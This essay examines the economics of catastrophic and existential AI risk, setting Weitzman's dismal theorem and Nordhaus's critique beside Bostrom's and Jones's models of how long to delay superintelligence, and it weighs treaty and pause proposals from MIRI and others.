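1. Let *C* be future consumption, with today's set at 1, and let *y* = ln *C*. People learn how widely *y* might vary from limited evidence, so its distribution *f*(*y*) has a fat tail. For very bad outcomes, *f*(*y*) falls only as a power of *y*.
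2. People get utility *C*^(1−η)/(1−η) from consumption, where η measures their risk aversion. An extra unit is then worth *C*^(−η). If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone living on half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone living on a hundredth of it.
3. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption, before discounting, is the average of *C*^(−η) over all outcomes:

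E[*C*^(−η)] = ∫ e^(−η*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

As *y* falls towards minus infinity, the first factor grows exponentially while the second shrinks only as a power of |*y*|. Their product therefore grows without bound, so the integral is infinite.

For the person with nine observations, if each unit in the table represents a fall in consumption by a factor of about 2.7, then between 10 and 20 units below average the probability density falls by a factor of about 740, while the value of an extra dollar rises by a factor of 485 million. If the spread were known, the density would fall by a factor of about 10^65 and the integral would be finite.

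Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost anything to guarantee the future one more unit of consumption. Weitzman thought it might apply to climate change. He estimated the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, based on 22 published studies and a rough allowance for extra greenhouse gases released by warming soils. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

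### The floor on consumption

Nobody can live on a millionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman set a floor below which people die. He derived it from a number, λ, that works like the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction, measured in multiples of present consumption. If η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and a society should give up this share of its consumption to avoid a probability *q* of destruction:

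*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

Ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher for a whole civilisation, but he could not say how much higher. His example, with a λ of 1,000 and a 0.5% risk, gives 83%. The other figures below follow from the same equations.

| λ | Share of consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk | To avoid a 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
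| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

The floor makes every answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on a number nobody knows. The floor also limits how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth in the worst outcomes. With η at 2, the limit is about 10,000 times its value today if λ is 100, and about a million times if λ is 1,000.

### Nordhaus's critique

William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, published a critique of the theorem in 2009. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he showed that the theorem implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. If the asteroid would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that spending would save 0.08 lives in expectation.

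Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, traces the absurdity to the utility function, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society with those preferences would pay the $10 trillion however small the probability. This is a strong objection to the version without a floor. With a floor and a λ of 1,000, the same society would pay only a hundred-millionth of its consumption to avoid the asteroid, or about $1 million if it consumed $100 trillion a year.

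Nordhaus also argues that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce the infinite result. In a simplified model, he supposes that the probability density of consumption *C* shrinks in proportion to *C*^*k* as *C* approaches zero. The expected value of extra consumption is then infinite only if η is at least *k* + 1. To estimate *k*, he examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Collapses were common, with output falling by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods. But the worst ones were rare enough to suggest a *k* of about 3, so η would have to be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists usually observe. These data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because they describe single countries that other countries could trade with and help.

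His most useful objection for policy is that the theorem does not evaluate policies. It gives the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, but governments choose between measures that change the odds of different outcomes. If no available measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures, however bad they are.

### Weitzman's reply

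In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity by capping the damage, cutting off the tail or changing the utility function. But the result then depends on where they put the cap or the cut, and nobody has good evidence for where it should go. He wanted economists to admit this to politicians instead of offering a precise answer that ignores the worst cases.

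Nordhaus warned that anyone who took the theorem seriously would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. Weitzman replied that he knew of only about half a dozen risks comparable to climate change, and that each deserved its own rough estimate. He also doubted that governments could wait and correct their policies later, since about a fifth of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 1,000 years.

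Suppose one expert uses a fat-tailed model, another uses a thin-tailed one, and a policymaker finds them equally credible. Weitzman argued that policy should lean towards the first expert. He compared the choice to hearing from one adviser that your house needs full fire insurance and from another that it needs none. Tossing a coin would be foolish, because being uninsured in a fire is much worse than paying for insurance you don't need. This argument does not depend on infinities, and it applies more easily outside climate change than the rest of his case. However, it does not show how much caution is justified, and Weitzman conceded that he could not say how much more to spend on cutting emissions.

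### When the theorem holds

Later critics noticed that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean that people should save everything. If people can guarantee future generations even a small amount of consumption, it can no longer fall to zero, and the value of saving more becomes finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can make such a guarantee, since a severe enough disaster would destroy the savings too.

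He therefore reworked the problem so that spending on prevention changes the odds of disaster and guarantees nothing. Suppose the probability of extreme warming falls as a power *g* of temperature, and consumption falls as a power γ of it. The calculation then has a finite answer only if:

*g* > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A widely used climate model sets γ at 2, and one theoretical distribution for the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide has a *g* of 2. With those values, the answer is infinite once η reaches 1.5, a moderate level of risk aversion. But that distribution describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and Millner shows that in a simple physical model, warming by any given date has an upper limit.

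The theorem also depends on prior beliefs about the spread. Millner notes that another standard way to represent ignorance gives the spread an exponential distribution, which he says would produce a thin tail. But for a known spread *s*, the expected value of extra consumption grows as e^(η²*s*²/2), so averaging it over an exponential distribution for *s* still gives infinity. A firm upper limit on *s* would make it finite.

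Millner thinks the convincing solution is a utility function in which even zero consumption is only finitely bad. Sufficiently improbable outcomes then don't affect which policy is best. But someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is, and asking the public may not settle it. Millner constructs a case in which each person's utility is bounded but the sum of their utilities is unbounded, because a tiny minority is extremely risk-averse.

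### What carries over to AI

We lack data on AI catastrophes, as we do on climate catastrophes, and nobody knows which model of an AI catastrophe is right. Weitzman's article lists "runaway computer systems" among the risks that rival climate change, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event. Neither works out what Weitzman's theorem would mean for AI.

The open-ended range of damage is harder to apply to AI. If only people now alive count and death is the worst that can happen to them, the loss cannot exceed 8 billion lives. The unknown is then mainly the probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the expected loss stays finite however uncertain people are. Weitzman's 0.5% example also has one probability and one loss, and its high answer comes from the value he places on survival, not from a fat tail.

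When data is scarce, risk estimates still depend on people's initial assumptions. Suppose one person begins by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and another does the same for every risk from 0 to 1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first person's estimate for the next year is 8.3% and the second's is 0.49%, a 17-fold difference that comes entirely from their initial assumptions.

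Fat tails can also matter when the death toll is capped at 8 billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people, and that reaching a toll a hundred times higher is always only ten times less likely, up to that cap. The chance that everyone dies is then about 1 in 900, and the expected toll is about 18 million. An analyst who ignored the worst outcome as too unlikely would miss half of that expected toll.

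The theorem's link between disaster and saving also fails for extinction, because extra consumption is enormously valuable to survivors who have almost nothing but worthless if nobody survives. Millner makes the related point about climate change that population must approach zero as consumption does. A welfare calculation that multiplies by the number of people alive then gives the worst outcomes less weight, and its total is finite if population falls fast enough. A dismal theorem for AI would therefore have to be about preventing extinction rather than saving for afterwards.

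On the impersonal view, the range of possible losses is again open-ended, because nobody knows how many future lives extinction would prevent. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If someone thinks larger futures are possible, and considers each tenfold increase in population half as likely as the last, then each increase adds five times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. This problem resembles Pascal's mugging, and the result again depends on the largest population someone chooses to include.

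### The tail of benefits

AI's benefits may also have a fat tail. Evidence about how much advanced AI could raise incomes is as limited as evidence about how much harm it could do, so the same reasoning about an unknown spread applies to very good outcomes.

Whether a fat tail of economic benefits matters depends on η. If η is 2, utility is −1/*C*. With today's consumption set to 1, unlimited wealth would raise utility from −1 to 0, and halving consumption would lower it by the same amount, to −2. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between unlimited wealth and slightly less than half of today's consumption, so even a very fat tail of benefits would hardly affect their decision.

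If η is below 1, the positions reverse, because zero consumption is only finitely bad while utility rises without limit as people grow richer. If *y* has a fat tail, the expected *benefit* of AI is then infinite, by the same mathematics that made Weitzman's expected value infinite. Economists usually choose an η above 1, which favours caution. But that choice describes how people value money, and it is less obvious that a second century of healthy life is worth much less than the first.

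On the impersonal view, AI might also allow a far larger future population. If the possible gains and losses both have infinite expected values, their difference is undefined. Anyone who uses fat tails to argue for restricting AI therefore needs a reason to think the bad tail matters more than the good one.

### Estimating the losses from frontier AI

A government could avoid some of this abstraction with even a rough distribution of the losses AI might cause. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build one, borrowed from American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme makes insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium, and the wind speed and direction.

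For AI, one team would write similarly detailed disaster scenarios. One example is a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. Multiplying the two gives an expected yearly loss. An event with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year and a cost of $500 billion would have an expected loss of $500 million a year. The teams would publish the result, add it to the estimates for other scenarios and repeat the process.

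Carpenter and colleagues keep the two groups separate so that underwriters can give a vivid but far-fetched story a very low probability. They also sort possible disasters into three categories: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their method moves disasters from the third category to the second, but its estimate always leaves out disasters nobody has thought of.

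The paper describes a procedure and does not estimate the losses from AI. It also assumes that the average loss is finite and that the loss distribution has a moment-generating function, which by Weitzman's definition means a thin tail. Carpenter and colleagues point out that other researchers have extended this type of model to more extreme losses, but the paper's model excludes the fat-tailed losses that Weitzman was concerned about.

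The method looks most promising for disasters like the subway attack, because underwriters know what hospital care and a closed transport system cost. It would help much less with human extinction, because insurers have no experience pricing an event after which nobody could make a claim. Their estimate of its probability would also be a judgement like those in the surveys.

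## The benefits lost by delay and the case for faster development

Many ways of reducing AI risk would also delay AI's benefits. People who favour faster development argue that people would die because of the delay, and the strength of their case depends on whose lives they count.

### Delay and future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, argued that each year humanity delays settling the reachable universe prevents an enormous number of happy lives. He concluded that people who count all future lives should still try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because a delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate.

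Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years after building advanced AI. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. The reduction would therefore be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. No realistic pause would last that long, so on the impersonal view the length of a pause hardly matters if it makes humanity safer.

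Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. On the impersonal view, a permanent ban would be almost as bad as extinction if advanced AI is the only way to achieve most of the future's potential value. In that case, a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by two percentage points would not be worth a 3% chance of becoming permanent.

In 2003, Bostrom thought that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion. The modification is large, because most people now alive will be dead within several decades, and a delay of that length could deprive them of nearly everything they might gain from AI.

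### Economic growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner acting for society chooses how many years, *T*, to use it before stopping for good. The planner maximises:

e^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(*c*)

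The first factor is the chance of surviving *T* years of AI, and *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at the consumption level reached by then. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with this ratio at about six.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
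|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The answers differ so much because extra consumption loses its value faster when risk aversion is higher. With a risk aversion of 1, called log utility, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to the value of their life however rich they are. A planner with log utility will accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Unlimited wealth would then make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is today, so no amount of growth could justify a risk of extinction above one in seven.

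AI might also help people live longer, and the value of extra years does not shrink in the same way. When Jones assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to about 25%, even for highly risk-averse planners. As a rough illustration, suppose 1% of people die each year and people discount the future by another 1% a year. The remaining life of an average person is then worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 / (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years, and a 25% risk of immediate death brings it back to 50.

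In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones's planner can't make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) extended the model to add that possibility. His first results contained a coding error. He released corrected code in August 2025, and it shows that a pause is best in some cases.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop AI to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease probably will, and fairly soon. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is wrong because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes.

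Bostrom begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

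This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the 1,400 years would become 60 and the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% limit depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for the life people can expect now, and the limit falls to 44%.

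Besides its medical assumption, Bostrom's limit depends on the political assumption that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

### How long to wait

Few people would choose between building superintelligence today and never building it. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by a fixed proportion, but some of the people who might have benefited die. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *k* is the rate at which the risk from AI shrinks, people should launch when the risk has fallen to:

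(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%. If the risk is 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, waiting a year would lower it to 18% and raise the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. This 2.5% proportional gain only just offsets the deaths of 2.5% of people in the meantime. The best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%. If the risk started at 5%, waiting a year would raise the chance of survival by only about half a percent, so launching immediately would be better.

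| Starting risk | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the work is done sooner, and it can also be shorter when research is very slow, because people gain little by waiting. Discounting lengthens the delay when the main benefit is a very long life, because much of that benefit lies centuries away. If life after superintelligence would also be far better than life now, discounting can shorten the delay, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

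Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. In that version, he discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that superintelligence doubles the quality of life. If the chance that AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when that chance is still 21%.

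These delays look too short, because Bostrom's death rate doesn't match the number of deaths he cites. If 170,000 people die every day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, not the 2.5% he uses. An average of 40 remaining years is consistent with this lower rate because most people will die when they are old. The people who miss out are those who die during a short wait, so the current death rate is the relevant one. Using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to about 6% when safety improves by 10% a year. The best delay for a 20% starting risk then rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for people now alive getting older.

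### A pause at the end

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the system they are worried about. In one scenario, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 5% a year during that time. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. The pause after developers finish the system should last about nine months if the risk starts at 20% and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

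In both cases, if people could skip the five years of development, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is the best argument in his paper for faster development because it does not assume that the risk is low. However, it requires developers to stop when they have a finished system and rivals close behind, which is when they would lose the most by stopping.

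Bostrom thinks the simplest way to pause is for a company that is ahead to use up its lead on safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt military projects, and an international one might drive work into secret programmes. Computers and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden advance in AI when it ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they count against early pauses more than late ones.

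### Consent and the interests left out

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, criticized the paper soon after it appeared. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

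The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because a patient decides for themselves and risks only their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that people can work out what serves various interests without settling who should make the decision. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about legitimacy. Majority consent has its own problem, because a healthy majority could outvote old, sick and very poor people, who have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain.

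Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this in the paper, and he told readers that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth analysing separately. He also argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake may want speed for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who already exist, and people who want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died have no corresponding reason to hurry.

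Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

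Supporters of faster development object that delay harms people too. In the same discussion, one of them argued that someone who stops a cancer cure from reaching a patient has harmed that patient, even if others call the loss a "foregone benefit". An opponent replied that we blame the factory that causes a cancer, but not the scientist who retires a year before finding the cure. A government that forbids AI research goes further than the retired scientist, because it stops other people's work. But it is also protecting people from a risk they didn't choose, so it has to consider that risk as well as the benefits of the research.

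### Killing 97% of people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of humanity that superintelligence would kill. The reader who had rerun the model noticed an uncomfortable consequence of this. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life has the same value as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years.

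Most people would find the second deal monstrous. But the first seems worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the second at least leaves survivors who can have children. The reader concluded that only someone who is completely selfish or would accept the second deal should accept the first.

Bostrom answered that 97% is simply the level of risk at which building superintelligence stops raising life expectancy in the simple model. He did not mean that such a risk is acceptable, and his later models include other considerations. He added that killing a random selection of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The second deal also leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances.

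The reader accepted the point about equality but replied that the later models have the same problem, since launching with a substantial risk is often the best choice in them. The comparison shows that people care about more than expected years of life. But we can't infer from it how much risk they should accept, because if they refuse both deals, everyone now alive will still die on the usual schedule.

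### Whether the launch would ever come

The same reader worried that people who followed Bostrom's model would never launch. Suppose the best delay is three years. If they repeat the calculation a year later, with a population that still has 40 years left on average, they might get three years again and keep postponing the launch.

The basic model doesn't lead to endless postponement, because safety progress lowers the risk while people wait, and they launch once it reaches a fixed level. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years after a year has passed. People would keep postponing only if safety research stalled or they kept lowering the risk they would accept.

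In a footnote, Bostrom explains that postponement could still be endless in practice if healthy middle-aged people always make the decision, because each new group may have its own reasons to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent this, but worries more about it if a single government or international body controls the launch.

### Why the acceptable risks differ so much

Among the economists, Growiec and Prettner find by far the lowest acceptable risks. They assume that AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount the future by 3% a year. A planner with log utility would accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28%, and with a risk aversion of 2 it is about 0.001%.

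High risk aversion explains only part of this. The planner's utility is zero when people consume barely enough to survive, so the results also depend on how far above that level consumption is today. The limits in the paper imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With a risk aversion of 2, it is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption. These figures are far higher than estimates of the value of a statistical life support.

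If we keep the rest of the model but use Jones's ratio of six, the limits are much higher:

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The planner still becomes much more cautious as risk aversion rises, but would no longer reject AI over a risk of 1%.

Growiec and Prettner count only the benefits of faster growth, whereas most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to cure ageing should therefore give more weight to the economists' stricter limits on risk, while someone who expects a cure should accept a higher risk if they count only people now alive and don't think other research would produce the cure anyway. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. One reader complained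 that he never estimates how likely such progress is without superintelligence, which is a significant gap in an argument based on people dying while they wait.

Growiec and Prettner also point out that a society may reasonably fear extinction more than its members fear death, because extinction, unlike one person's death, leaves no children or neighbours to carry on. An individual's willingness to risk surgery is therefore a poor guide to what humanity should risk. They add that a few political leaders or company executives will probably make the decision, and may fear catastrophe much less than everyone else does.

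### Waiting to learn more

Most of these models treat the risk as known. If people can learn more about it, they have another reason to wait, because they can launch later but can't undo an extinction. Suppose AI is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If a year of research would show for certain whether AI is safe, people could wait and launch only if it was. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80, minus the value lost through a year's delay. Waiting would be better unless that loss was more than 60, even though launching now has a positive expected value.

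The advantage of waiting would mostly disappear if people could switch off a dangerous system before it did much damage. It would also disappear if the year of research taught them nothing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society should adopt a new technology gradually when it is still learning whether the technology is harmful. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity and is large enough, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

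Safety tests can either lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. When Bostrom added them to his model, they lengthened the average delay in one scenario from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowered the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shortened the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 because people could launch sooner when the tests went well, although the average risk rose slightly. The tests made people better off on average in both cases, but they are useful only if whoever is in charge will act on bad results.

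In a November 2026 paper on pacing AI, Gan roughly estimates what a delay of up to a year might achieve. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the normal pace. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can run its original research programme with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. In Gan's main example, the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

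Slowing down is less effective if a company doesn't use the time for safety research. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a more capable system from the danger of having the current one in use. Developing AI at half the speed leaves the first danger unchanged and increases the second, because each system stays in use longer.

Gan measures the harm of delay in lost services, but we can also compare the result with Bostrom's main concern, the people who would die during the delay. About 0.8% of people now alive would die during a year's delay, while everyone else's chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 25% to 92%. On those figures, even someone who counts only existing people and expects AI to cure ageing should support the delay. But the 75% risk and the productivity of safety research both come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Someone who starts from a 5% risk and expects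 it to fall by only a tenth in a year would gain half a percentage point of safety by waiting, so they should want to launch now if they accept Bostrom's other assumptions.

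## How the case changes when the probability is high

Objections about Pascal's mugging and future generations matter most when an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe will probably happen soon has a simpler reason to prevent it, which is that they expect to die in it.

The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive and cost a typical person 40 years of life.

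| Risk | Expected deaths | Expected loss for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 2 weeks of life |
| 10% | 800 million | 4 years |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 36 years |

Suppose halting AI development would remove the whole risk but shorten a person's life by two years by delaying new medicines. The halt would not be worthwhile for them if the risk were 0.1%, but it would be at 10%, even if they cared only about themselves. At 90%, almost any halt that worked would be worthwhile. The main exception is someone who expects superintelligence to give them another thousand years of life, the kind of assumption behind Bostrom's 97% limit.

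The proposed remedies also become more drastic as the estimates rise. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from a chance of at least 1% that superintelligence arrives within five years, and recommends caution and research. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown, verified by the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence.

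Axios compares a 10% risk to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, so estimates this high don't come only from a few obscure pessimists. But Bostrom's objection to the Russian roulette comparison applies here too, because a passenger who stays on the ground is safe.

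### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction, because those methods can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward.

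They don't present this as an expected-value argument. One defender says in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that in the book they make a claim about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, and don't ask readers to adopt a probability above 90%. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) altogether. His reasons, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, include that the number leaves out what people will do about the risk, that people with the same number may have very different reasons for it, and that it has become a marker of identity, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

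A single p(doom) figure can leave out information that matters for policy. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence, if built, would be 90% likely to kill everyone, but gives only a 20% chance that anyone will build it, because they expect a ban. Another thinks it would be 20% likely to kill everyone and gives a 90% chance that someone will build it. Both have a p(doom) of 18%, but the first has much more reason to make sure the ban happens.

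This is a good argument against p(doom), but not against expected value, which requires the probability of each outcome *given the act*. Yudkowsky's question is also imprecise without a probability. Readers asked him whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it lowers the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%. Even the preamble to the draft treaty on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, justifies the treaty's measures on the grounds that they will "reduce the chance of human extinction".

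Their certainty about the danger affects which remedies they consider. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects advice to campaign about deepfakes or bioterrorism instead of extinction, because measures against those problems would do little to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Someone unsure about these questions could accept that the book's reasoning may be right and still put the probability far below 90%.

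### The draft treaty and the 10% claim

MIRI's governance researchers argue that the case for a halt doesn't depend on such high estimates. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they set out a treaty led by the United States and China.

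The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for training runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that would make AI more capable or help people evade the limits.

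In a May 2026 summary for MIRI, Harris explains that under the draft, states could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. A state could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the halt might last decades, which makes the 10% claim harder to defend. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.24 billion people would die during a 20-year halt. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the halt would have to eliminate an AI risk above about 16% to save more present lives than it lost. If superintelligence would have saved a tenth of them, the threshold would be 1.6%. A 10% risk is therefore enough for someone who expects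 modest medical benefits or counts future generations, but not for everyone.

If enforcement had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, it would cause 10 million deaths in expectation. That is more than the 8 million expected deaths from a 0.1% risk of extinction, but far fewer than the 800 million from a 10% risk.

### The logistic success curve

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself make each unit of effort more valuable. Yudkowsky thinks of success at a hard problem as following an S-shaped "logistic success curve", a phrase that appears in the title of one of his dialogues, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Applied to the probability of catastrophe, *p*, the curve is:

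*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* is the logarithm of the odds of catastrophe, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If a unit of effort lowers *x* by a small amount *a*, the risk falls by about *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). The last column below uses *a* = 0.1.

| Risk | *p*(1 − *p*) | Fall in risk from one unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 points |

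Extra effort is unlikely to change the outcome when the risk is 1%, because humanity will probably survive without it, or when the risk is 99%, because so many things have to go right that fixing one of them rarely matters. At 99.99%, the same unit of effort has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference, so the Pascal's mugging objection becomes relevant again.

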